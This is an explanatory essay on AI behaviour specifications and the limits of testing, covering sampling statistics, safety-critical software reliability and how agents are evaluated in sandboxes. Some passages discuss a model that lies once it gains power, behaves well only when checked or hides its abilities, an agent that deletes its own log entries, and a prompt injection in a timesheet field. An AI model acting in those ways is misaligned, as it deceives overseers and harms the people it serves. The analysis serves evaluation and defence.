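Both checks miss a case that no rule covers if all the models handle it in the same wrong way. Suppose all twelve models read the child's weight of 44 as kilograms when the nurse meant pounds. Their scores are identical, so D is 0, and the specification doesn't mention units. Such shared mistakes are likely because companies train their models on much the same human writing. The choice of requests leaves other gaps. Safety filters blocked many attempts to generate requests about biological and chemical dangers, so these are under-represented. The values came from conversations with Claude, and nobody knows how well those represent what an agent encounters in a payroll office.

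A request designed to force a conflict can also make weak preferences look strong. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values but also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". Models gave one of these two answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The problem is smaller in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who let models answer freely and included a middle score for balanced answers. Some of the disagreement may still come from models with no firm preference, and rewriting a rule would be the wrong response to that.

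### What deployers leave out of their prompts

Even with a perfect Model Spec, the hospital would still have to write its own prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to requirements that a deployer forgets to include. They give the example of a travel adviser whose prompt covers tone, budget and bookings but not visas, so a traveller who follows its advice could be turned away at the border.

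The study used three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and 20 plausible requirements for each. The requirements came from prompts published online, brainstorming by a language model and an analysis of errors in real outputs. Three people reviewed the candidates, and a requirement stayed if at least one thought it important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement was stated in some prompts and missing from others. Short programs or a language model then checked the outputs against all 20. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the language model's verdicts 95.6% of the time.

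The main experiment used Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. In the other 58.9%, it may still have met the requirement in most outputs. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6%.

Models reliably guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather. The pharmacy's rule to ask for a weight if the record contains none is also conditional. Models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when Yang and colleagues left them out, which suggests that deployers are poor at telling which requirements they need to state.

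Models' success at meeting unstated requirements was also less stable when the prompt or the model changed. Across prompts, success rates varied more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama, and found that after an update the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For instance, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and a deployer who had never asked for skimmable outputs would have had no reason to test for this.

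Stating every requirement in the prompt makes models less likely to meet each one. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama, so a typical GPT-4o output missed almost three of the 19. Some of the requirements conflicted, but many failures did not come from conflicts. Yang and colleagues had more success with a program that searched for the best subset to state. It improved the average by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, but it needed a checker for every requirement, including the unstated ones, so it could not help with requirements that nobody had thought of.

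Replacing the long list with a ranking of values does not look promising either. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of 16 values into its prompt, the model's choices often matched the ranking less well than without it.

Yang and colleagues note that their prompts were synthetic, that 60 requirements is a small number, and that they did not observe deployers at work. Newer models probably guess more requirements and follow longer lists of them. In the study, the reasoning model o3-mini reliably guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, a fifth more than Llama. But even a better model needs relevant information to guess from. It can learn from its training data that most travellers abroad need to think about visas, but not that one hospital's nurses record weights in pounds.

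### Rules or judgement

A developer can write explicit rules for the cases it anticipates, or describe good values and trust the model to apply them. The Model Spec relies more on rules and the constitution more on judgement, though each uses both.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends writing detailed rules. When the rules are public, people can tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or follows the policy, and they can argue for a different policy. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide what that means. OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model would not solve this problem, because people disagree about values and often no answer is acceptable to everyone. Rules also help when a model cannot work something out or does not know enough about the user's situation.

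Rules that make up for a model's limited ability can become obsolete as models improve. The Model Spec once advised models to show their working on hard calculations, which newer models learn to do without the advice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the revision of 18 August 2026 removed outdated guidance for models that predate step-by-step reasoning. A rule that makes up for missing information will not become obsolete in this way, because a more capable model has no more information about the hospital than its predecessor did.

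Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but it prefers judgement for most purposes because rules don't cover every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, while OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. The constitution uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts.

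Critics have found weaknesses in both. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany observes that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles rather than clear rules. But he credits it with concrete tools, including ranked priorities and worked examples, and with being open that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that an early 2025 version of OpenAI's document let whoever held the top level of authority change all the other rules. OpenAI has since put its firmest rules at the root level, where no message can override them, although OpenAI can still rewrite the document.

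The stress test weakens the case for rules, because three capable models given the full text often disagreed about what it required. Broad principles may not do better, since judges would probably agree even less often on whether an answer was wise. For a few grave harms, a fixed rule seems better. Hardly any deployer has a legitimate need for help with a bioweapons attack, and the model can apply the rule without knowing where it is deployed. Judgement is more useful when circumstances vary and the conversation reveals them. If the conversation leaves them out, as with the two people asking about a painkiller, neither approach works until someone adds the missing fact.

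Rules also give testers something definite to check. Alongside its 2026 essay, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a small set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. The company reports that newer models comply more often, and attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer policies. It also concedes that no training process can cover all the rare situations that appear only when models are used at scale.

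## What a finite number of tests can show

Once a rule is definite enough to check, a tester can run a model on many inputs and count how often it breaks the rule. Nobody can try every input, so the tester has to use this count to estimate how often the model would break the rule on the rest. The accuracy of that estimate depends on which inputs the tester chose and how many.

### Averages and the worst environment

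Wiesbrock's classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so it scored 94%, 86% or 90.7% depending on the mix of pictures. If the seller had promised a German customer 90%, the tester who got 94% would accept the program and the tester who got 86% would reject it, though both did the arithmetic correctly. The program keeps the promise with the German proportions of cats and dogs, which give 90.7%, but it would score below 90% in any country where dogs outnumber cats.

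Each of these scores is an average weighted by the mix, and the calculation works for any number of environments. If environment e accounts for a share wₑ of all uses, and the system gets a fraction aₑ of those uses right, its overall accuracy is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where the shares add up to 1. The worst-case accuracy is simply the smallest of the aₑ, which is 85% for the classifier, and the shares have no effect on it.

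A low overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate in a rare environment. Suppose one in every 1,000 uses of an assistant takes place in a hospital pharmacy, where 10% of its answers are wrong, and it makes no mistakes anywhere else. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. More generally, if environment e accounts for a fraction wₑ of uses, an overall failure rate of p allows a failure rate of up to p/wₑ in that environment. A tester who has shown that the overall rate is at most 1 in 10,000 therefore knows only that the pharmacy's rate is at most 10%. If the pharmacy accounted for only 1 in 10,000 uses, the assistant could get every answer there wrong and still have an overall rate within that limit.

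In Wiesbrock's railway example, a detector is required to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly one in 100 million, so the detector would pass even though it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the tester must show that the limit holds for each group, using tests drawn from the situations in which members of that group appear.

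An insurer predicting the total number of claims needs the average, while a patient in the pharmacy needs the pharmacy's figure. But the worst case depends on how finely the tester divides up the uses. If the division is fine enough, the worst "environment" is a single question that the assistant always gets wrong, and almost any system has such a question. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the tester lists the environments compared.

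### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system fails each time with probability p, and one result has no influence on the next. The probability that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a clean run to be unlikely if the failure rate is at or above the limit, and usually sets that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact number is 29,956 tests, or about 30,000. If the assistant's true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, it would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

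Raising confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of tests needed by about half, to about 4.6/p, where p is the failure rate to be shown. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests. The paper treats each input as a ball in an urn, which holds inputs in the proportions the software will receive in use. It conjectures that many programs built into equipment are small enough to be tested millions of times easily.

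A good system may still fail such a test. One whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. A tester can reduce this risk by allowing some failures and running more tests. Wiesbrock gives a formula for this, based on the risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. With both risks set at 5%, it takes about 315,000 tests to distinguish a true rate of 1 in 20,000 from the limit of 1 in 10,000.

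To show that the limit holds in each of 1,000 environments, the tester needs 30,000 clean tests in each, or 30 million in all. Even then, if the assistant's failure rate were exactly at the limit in all 1,000, about 50 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the tester can divide the 5% chance of error by 1,000, which raises the number of tests to about 99,000 per environment, or 99 million in all. Results from the code repository can reduce the number of tests needed in the pharmacy only if there is reason to think the assistant behaves similarly in both.

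A large developer can run many copies of a model at once, so 30 million short tests may be feasible. But someone must also decide whether each output is a failure. At one minute per output, this would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. Another language model could check the outputs, but the one Yang and colleagues used to check prompts disagreed with human reviewers on 4.4% of verdicts. That is 440 times the failure rate the tester is trying to rule out. A checker that misses half of all failures at random doubles the number of tests needed. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as doses calculated from a weight in pounds, running more tests will not reveal failures of that kind.

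The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the situations in which people will use the system. Testers who write their own questions are not drawing from those situations. If they write 30 questions and rephrase each one 1,000 times, they have 30,000 tests, but whether the assistant fails may depend almost entirely on the question and hardly at all on its wording. The tests would then give little more evidence than 30 would, enough only to show a failure rate below about 10%. Developers can get closer to real use by sampling past conversations, or by attaching probabilities to a written model of the operating conditions, as Wiesbrock does.

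The uses and the system must also stay the same. A new group of users changes the distribution, and a new version of the model changes p. If the assistant fails on test 29,000 and the developer retrains it, the earlier passes came from a different model, so strictly the count starts again at zero.

### Combinatorial testing

Software testers often want to cover many conditions with few tests, without needing to estimate a failure rate. Suppose they describe an assistant's situation by ten factors, such as the user's occupation, the language, the length of the conversation and the type of record, each with five possible values. This gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. In combinatorial testing, they test a subset in which every pair of values from two different factors occurs at least once.

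Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to cover. A single test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors. At least 25 tests are needed, because each test can include only one of the 25 combinations for any two factors. Bryce, Lei and colleagues report that as few as 45 tests cover every pair of values for 20 factors with five values each, where the full number of combinations is more than 95 trillion. Deleting ten of the factors from those tests leaves all the remaining pairs covered, so ten factors need at most 45 tests.

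The method works because most faults in ordinary software come from an interaction between only a few parameters, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei explain in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. In a web server application described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures. Two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer values caused almost 90% in total.

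Covering every pair is also a good way to reach rare situations. Suppose 1% of users write in Welsh, 1% of records belong to newborn babies, and the two are unrelated. Only one use in 10,000 combines them, so a tester who samples real uses needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the combination at least once. Testing every pair will include it within 45 tests.

But these 45 tests can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the tester chose them for variety and ignored how often each situation occurs. In Wiesbrock's example, a combinatorial tester would use about as many long-snouted cats as short-snouted ones, whatever the proportions in Germany. He reports experiments in which choosing tests with even a rough statistical model of the environment worked significantly better than choosing them combinatorially. Weighting the results afterwards wouldn't give a failure rate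 either, because nearly all of the 9.8 million combinations are untested. Even if the 45 tests had been drawn at random from real use, passing them all would show only that the failure rate is below about 6.4%.

Tests can also miss failures that occur only when three conditions are present together. In the pharmacy, a dangerous dose may occur only when the patient is a child, the weight is in pounds and the pharmacist does not check the draft. Three factors with five values each have 125 combinations, so 45 tests leave at least 80 untried. Passing one test does not show that a combination is safe either, since a language model may answer one wording correctly and fail on the next.

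Bryce and colleagues consider it an advantage that testers need only a list of parameters and their possible values, not knowledge of how the program works. For a general-purpose assistant, this list is difficult to compile. A tester can cover every pair of values on it and still miss a factor that nobody listed, such as grammatical tense.

### Aircraft software and road miles

Engineers knew the limits of measuring reliability by counting failures long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers systems on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement was a probability of failure of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so a tester with one copy would expect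 to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is 114 years. Butler and Finelli calculated that a tester would need to see three failures to keep the test's error rates reasonable, which would take 342 years.

Fixing faults and extrapolating the trend in the failure rate may not save testers enough time to make testing practical. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years.

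Another hope was to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, a given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose the pair fails together once in 10 million hours because programmers tend to make the same mistakes. A tester could run both versions for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. The same doubt applies to using several language models to check one another, since their mistakes may also coincide.

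Butler and Finelli describe one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the tester could expect to finish in about 1.3 years. This is encouraging for AI systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. They also accept that experiments can measure moderate reliability, which they define as between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10 million hours. Bev Littlewood of City University London likewise found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

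A failure limit of 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough for a system with many users. At that rate, an assistant that answers 100 million requests a day produces 10,000 failures a day. This may be tolerable for clumsy wording, but not for fatal advice. To show that fatal advice occurs less than once in a billion answers, a tester would need 3 billion tests without a single case. For a serious harm that arises only in the pharmacy, all of those tests would have to come from there.

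*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles without a death, which by the formula shows only that their death rate was below about 210 times the human rate. The table gives the distances needed to answer more useful questions with 95% confidence, and the time each would take 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

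| What the tester wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% better than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

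The figures in the last row give the tester an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take much more driving to detect, and a 5% reduction in deaths would require 215 billion miles. The human rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and has been falling, so cars that are safer than the drivers of one year might not be safer than those of a later year.

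Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, is more optimistic. He calculates that driverless fleets in California, the United States and China need only millions of miles to show with 95% confidence that they meet a target for fatal crashes. His figure for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles, because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes. The disagreement with Kalra and Paddock may be smaller than it looks, because their smallest figure for deaths is also in the millions and their figures in the billions are for harder questions. The Swedish result supports their main point, that safety becomes harder to demonstrate as the standard of comparison gets safer.

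In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra notes that a fleet of 10,000 cars could do in six weeks the test driving that takes 100 cars more than 12 years, and concludes that "widespread deployment will be the true test". Testing through deployment makes other road users part of the experiment. AI developers can also get large samples of real use by releasing a model, but they will be slower to learn from it, because a fatal crash gets reported, while a patient harmed by a wrong dose may never find out that an AI assistant suggested it.

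### Arvan's argument about learned goals

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that testing has a limit which no number of tests could overcome. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article from January 2025, he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. The first is to tell humans the truth. The second is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie to achieve its goals. Every test before that date would fit both rules equally well. The date has passed, but any later one would serve, and so would any other condition that the tests did not include. The argument runs as follows:

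1. Researchers can observe a model in only a finite number of situations, whether they study its outputs or the activity inside it.
2. For any good rule that fits their observations, infinitely many bad rules fit just as well and differ only in situations that nobody has observed.
3. The observations therefore can't establish which rule the model has learned.
4. The unobserved situations include the most dangerous ones, such as real power over humanity, which no safe test can reproduce.

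Arvan builds on an old problem about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald examined so far is green, but also "grue", which means green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence supports both descriptions, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

The formula for failure-free tests gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations like those in the sample. A sample of chatbot conversations from 2025, for example, contains no conversations from 2026 and no cases in which the model controls a power grid. If the model behaves differently in those situations, the tester cannot learn how from the limit.

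Arvan is right that tests cannot prove what a model has learned, but the same reasoning applies to gravity. Everything people have seen so far fits a law under which gravity stops in 2030. Nobody takes this law seriously, because it adds a complication that no evidence supports. The infinite number of bad rules that fit the test results doesn't make them likely either. If the first has a probability of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and each later one half of the one before, their total probability is only 1%.

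This answer works well against rules that depend on an arbitrary date, but less well against rules that depend on conditions training could have taught the model to notice. "Behave well when someone is checking" is a short rule, and a model trained on checked answers might learn it as easily as "behave well". Arvan adds that language models can recognise tests and conceal their abilities. Judging how likely a model is to learn such a rule requires evidence about how models learn, and the number of possible rules provides none.

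Tests do rule out many bad rules, so Arvan goes too far when he also claims that safety testing can give at best an illusion of having solved the problem. If the tester can recognise a lie, a model that lies in 1% of ordinary conversations has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them undetected. Arvan instead proposes controlling AI much as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But this also requires predicting how a model will respond to rewards and penalties in new situations, so it faces the same difficulty he raises about testing.

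### The hardware divider

One reply to Arvan is that, by the same reasoning, nobody could build a reliable divider, the circuit in a processor that divides one number by another. Two 64-bit inputs have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Yet people rely on dividers every day. But in 1994 a faulty divider in Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. Intel then turned to formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a design meets its specification.

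Long division shows how a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. After each step, the part of the number processed so far equals the divisor times the quotient so far, plus a remainder smaller than the divisor. An engineer who proves that a step always preserves this relation has proved it for any number of steps, and so for every pair of inputs. Real dividers use faster methods, but engineers can reason about them the same way. They can also rule out a circuit that divides correctly until 2030, the divider's version of Arvan's second rule, because the circuit diagram shows that the circuit receives no information about the date.

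The reply therefore depends on two features of a divider that a language model lacks. Arithmetic defines the right answer for every pair of numbers, and engineers designed the divider and know what each part does. Nobody has a formula for the right answer to every question a pharmacist might ask a language model. Training sets the parameters of a neural network, and Wiesbrock notes that nobody knows what the individual parameters mean. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, say that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. NASA concluded from Butler and Finelli's results that developers of life-critical systems must use formal methods, but nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large language model.

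For conventional software, incomplete evidence of good design can also make up for a shortage of tests. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose starting from the assessors' confidence that a program has no faults. If they are justifiably 90% confident, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, and a record of failure-free use can raise that chance. With a neural network, assessors have almost no such confidence to start from. Wiesbrock expects an AI system always to retain some shortcomings, so the probability that it has none is close to zero.

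Engineers can still prove things about ordinary software placed around a model. The payroll office could send the assistant's payments to the bank through a small program that rejects any payment without a clerk's approval. If programmers prove that this program works, the assistant cannot pay anyone through it without approval, whatever rule the assistant has learned. The office must still make sure that the assistant cannot forge an approval or reach the bank another way. No comparable program could check the assistant's answer to an anonymous question about painkillers, because the right answer depends on who is asking.

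## From a sandbox result to a claim about deployment

Testers usually run tool-using assistants in a sandbox, so 2,000 simulated pay runs without a failure are first of all a result about the simulation. Singh and colleagues set out what must be true before that result can support a conclusion about the real payroll office.

A pay run shows how the eight parts of their sandbox model work together. A tester enters the same timesheet twice, which is one of the conditions she can vary (C). The assistant (U) finds both copies in the imitation payroll database (E) and orders two payments to one employee. Network rules (B) direct the orders to a stand-in for the bank, and the monitors (M) log them. A switch (I) then halts the run because the total is over a limit. The tester saves the log, along with the versions of the model and the database (A). She also notes a remaining risk (R): the sandbox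 has no clerk, and a clerk in the real office might spot the duplicate or approve it out of habit.

"No money was lost" is a true summary of this run, but it can mislead because money would have been lost if the switch had not stopped the run. Singh and colleagues warn about records that do not show whether the system recovered by itself, a supervisor rescued it, or the test equipment suppressed the failure. If the tester forgets to save the model's version, nobody can tell six months later which assistant made the mistake.

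To prevent such misreadings, they propose a standard form for claims. Filled in for the payroll assistant, it might read:

> Assistant U sent no payment without a clerk's approval (property P) in 2,000 pay runs in sandbox S, with halt switch I and logs M, under assumptions Λ. Its failure rate on such runs is therefore below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence (qualification Q). This result supports the deployment claim D, that the assistant will send no unapproved payment in the real office, only as far as Λ justifies it.

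The number of tests affects only Q. With 200,000 clean pay runs, the limit would fall to 0.0015%, but the assumptions in Λ would be no better supported.

### Six kinds of assumption

Λ covers fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. Any of these can fail while the assistant's score stays perfect.

Fidelity means that the imitation environment behaves like the real one in the respects that matter to the claim. Suppose the stand-in bank confirms every payment at once. A real bank sometimes accepts a payment and then loses the connection before confirming it, and an assistant that retries will pay the employee twice. Tests with the stand-in bank will never reveal this error, however many are run. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a task can run in a simulator and still have low fidelity, for example because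 the simulated tools respond differently from the real ones. Researchers sometimes accept low fidelity deliberately. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of agents that give orders to other agents, the sandbox answered every tool call as if it had succeeded. That is enough to measure whether an agent is willing to do something harmful, which was the aim, but not how the agent behaves when a call fails.

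The coverage assumption is that the tests include the important events that might occur in deployment. If they don't, even a perfect copy of the bank is of little use. For example, if every pay run starts from a fresh copy of the database, testers never see how the assistant handles December's payroll when the records already contain eleven months of its own mistakes. Coverage also includes what attackers might do. An employee could write an instruction in the notes field of a timesheet telling the assistant to change a colleague's bank details, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. If no tester tried this, the 2,000 clean runs are no evidence that the assistant would ignore the instruction.

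Observability requires the monitors to record everything the claim depends on. If they count only correct payments, they will not detect that the assistant also copied the salary file into a shared folder. Monitors can also overcount. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that call tools, reports 1,602 deleted files and 338 unauthorised accesses to medical records across 16,822 simulated cases. Some of its simulated tools log an attempted operation without checking the target, so these totals may include operations that would have failed in a real system. The benchmark's documentation warns that the totals are not counts of real harms. They are reasonable evidence of what models attempt, but much weaker evidence of the damage the models would do.

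The containment assumption limits the harm during the test. It fails if someone copies the payroll database into the sandbox without noticing that it contains a working password for the tax authority's filing service, because the assistant could then submit a real tax return. The office also needs evidence about containment for its deployment claim. If the office relies on account permissions to stop unapproved payments, someone has to test those permissions, and that can't be done in a sandbox with no real account.

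Transfer is the assumption that a result from one setting holds in another. The sandbox may copy the London office accurately, yet the company may install the assistant in Lyon, where the tax rules and pay cycles differ. Repeating the London result does not help, because a sandbox that is wrong about Lyon will be wrong in the same way every time. Published claims about agents are often vague about which settings they cover. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare three systems whose developers all claimed that their systems generalise. One handled objects in various indoor rooms, another did so both indoors and outdoors, and the third did web tasks in areas such as travel and shopping. Zhang, Yang and colleagues want developers to state where each claim falls in a hierarchy of industries and tasks, such as ticket booking within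 travel within the web. This would make claims easier to compare, but an agent that works on one airline's website would still need a test on another's.

Governance concerns who may review the test record and how it is used in the decision. A manager might read "passed" and give the assistant unlimited access to the bank, although no test included a payment above £5,000. Reviewers may also need the record long after the test. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* considers the case of an evaluator that discovers after three months that it misconfigured a test environment. The customer will want to know whether its own runs were affected, and the evaluator can answer only if it kept the version and configuration used for each run.

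### The weakest-link rule

Singh and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim on fifteen dimensions rather than adding these points up into a score. The dimensions include observability, containment, reproducibility, timing and the use of deliberate attacks and faults. Evidence is Strong if it consists of documented measurements that a reviewer can inspect, Moderate if a capability is documented and plausible but not fully validated, and Weak if it is partial or indirect. A dimension with no evidence is Absent. Under the rule, a dimension also counts as Absent if the public evidence is too thin to judge.

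Let Rel(D) be the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for the deployment claim D, and let e(d) be the grade on dimension d. The highest grade that anyone may give the claim is then

L(D) = min e(d), taken over all d in Rel(D)

A claim is no stronger than its weakest necessary support. Averaging the grades would let excellent logs make up for a missing boundary.

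One of their four worked examples is an agent tested on WebArena and ToolSandbox. WebArena consists of web applications that testers run on their own servers, and ToolSandbox provides tools whose responses depend on earlier calls. The agent completes most of its tasks, and somebody concludes that it can safely use real accounts. The grades below apply if the testers kept complete records but did not test for prompt injection or irreversible effects.

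| Dimension | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Strong | The record shows every step the agent took |
| Reproducibility | Strong | Others can repeat the same versions of the tasks |
| Attacks and faults | Weak | No test hid instructions in the content the agent read |
| Transfer of consequences | Weak | The tools did not reproduce irreversible effects of real services |
| Containment | Absent | Nothing shows that permission limits would restrain the agent on a real account |

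The lowest grade is Absent, so the test results do not support the claim at all. Neither another 10,000 tasks nor a thorough set of prompt injection tests would change this, although the injection tests could raise one of the Weak grades to Strong. The results can support the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with the powers it had in the sandbox. That claim does not cover real accounts, so Rel(D) no longer includes containment of real accounts.

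"Absent" describes the evidence, and the agent might still behave well with a real account. The grades are also not probabilities. Suppose a claim depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true. The lowest of these chances is 90%, but the chance that all five are true is only 59%. The lowest grade is therefore an upper limit on confidence, and can be far too high as an estimate. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions together may not be sufficient even if every grade is Strong. They ran no new experiments for the four examples. The grades are their judgements, based on published descriptions of the platforms and on stated conditions, and other assessors might grade the same evidence differently.

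The rule also gives a claim with one Weak dimension the same grade as a claim with nine, so Singh and colleagues keep the full list of grades next to the minimum. A more serious limitation is that the result depends on which dimensions the assessor considers necessary. Singh and colleagues derive the list from technical standards and a threat analysis, and they forbid removing a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. Where no standard settles the matter, the assessor has to explain the choice. Such standards exist for cars and industrial plants, but much more is left to the assessor's judgement for an office assistant with access to email, files and a bank account. A company that wants to release a product also has a motive to keep the list short.

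Sometimes an engineer can legitimately shorten the list by changing the system. If a verified payment filter sits between the assistant and the bank, the claim that no unapproved payment leaves the office depends mainly on the filter and much less on how faithfully the sandbox imitated timesheets. The assessor then needs evidence about the filter, including that the assistant cannot edit the approvals the filter checks.

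The test record needs similar protection. An agent that can write to its own log might delete the entry for an unapproved payment, and reviewers would then grade the test without knowing about the payment. Singh and colleagues count this as an attack on the sandbox even if nothing harmful gets out, because a false record can lead people to approve a dangerous system. Under their rule, the weakest points set the grade, so a forger has to conceal all of them. If containment and attack testing are both Weak, falsifying the record of only one leaves the grade unchanged.

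### How developers build sandboxes for agents

The realism of an agent's sandbox depends largely on what happens when the agent calls a tool. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) distinguishes real tools, replies invented by a language model, and programmed imitations that keep track of their own state. Real tools give the most authentic responses. Programmed imitations are cheaper and faster to run, but building them takes considerable manual work.

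Testers can often run real software on an isolated machine. WebArena does this with web applications. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team ran agents in isolated containers and on Ubuntu, macOS and Android virtual machines. A payroll office could install its actual payroll program in the same way, and the error messages and side effects would be genuine. But it could not install the bank's software, because the bank does not release it. The Qwen Team lists such proprietary systems, along with irreversible operations, as cases where running the real system is not feasible.

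A programmer can write a substitute for these. The stand-in bank might be a short program that keeps a table of balances, subtracts each payment and returns a confirmation. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, such tools change only data in the computer's memory and use no real services or passwords. The benchmark τ-bench imitates customer service at an airline and a shop. *Gecko* (2026) describes scripted tools of this kind as precise in the cases people designed them for, but hard to extend to others. This is a serious drawback for a general-purpose assistant, since somebody would have to write a new set of tools for each workplace.

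Scripted tools can also differ from the real ones in ways that the documentation does not reveal. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared imitations of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded calls to the real tools, including 25 that had failed. Each comparison began under the same conditions as the real call. Imitations based only on the documentation returned generic error messages, whereas Lark returns specific codes. Adding observations of how the real tools behaved made the imitations' responses roughly three times as similar to the real ones on two measures of text overlap. Such details matter because an agent uses the error message to decide what to do next. For example, it may retry a duplicate payment if the error is "payment failed" instead of "duplicate payment rejected".

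### Tools imitated by a language model

The third method avoids writing a program for each tool. ToolEmu, introduced in 2023, used a language model to imitate the tools, so a tester could test an agent with a bank or a door lock just by describing what the tool does. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of emulation before an agent gets access to real tools, because it can expose risky actions, such as deleting records or transferring money, without real consequences.

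*PhGPO* (2026) describes one such simulator. For each tool call, a language model receives the tool's name and description, the agent's arguments, the user's request and a shortened history of recent calls. It then writes a brief reply in the style of a real tool. The simulator keeps no table of balances, so if a payment from early in the run has dropped out of the shortened history, the model may invent a balance that doesn't reflect it.

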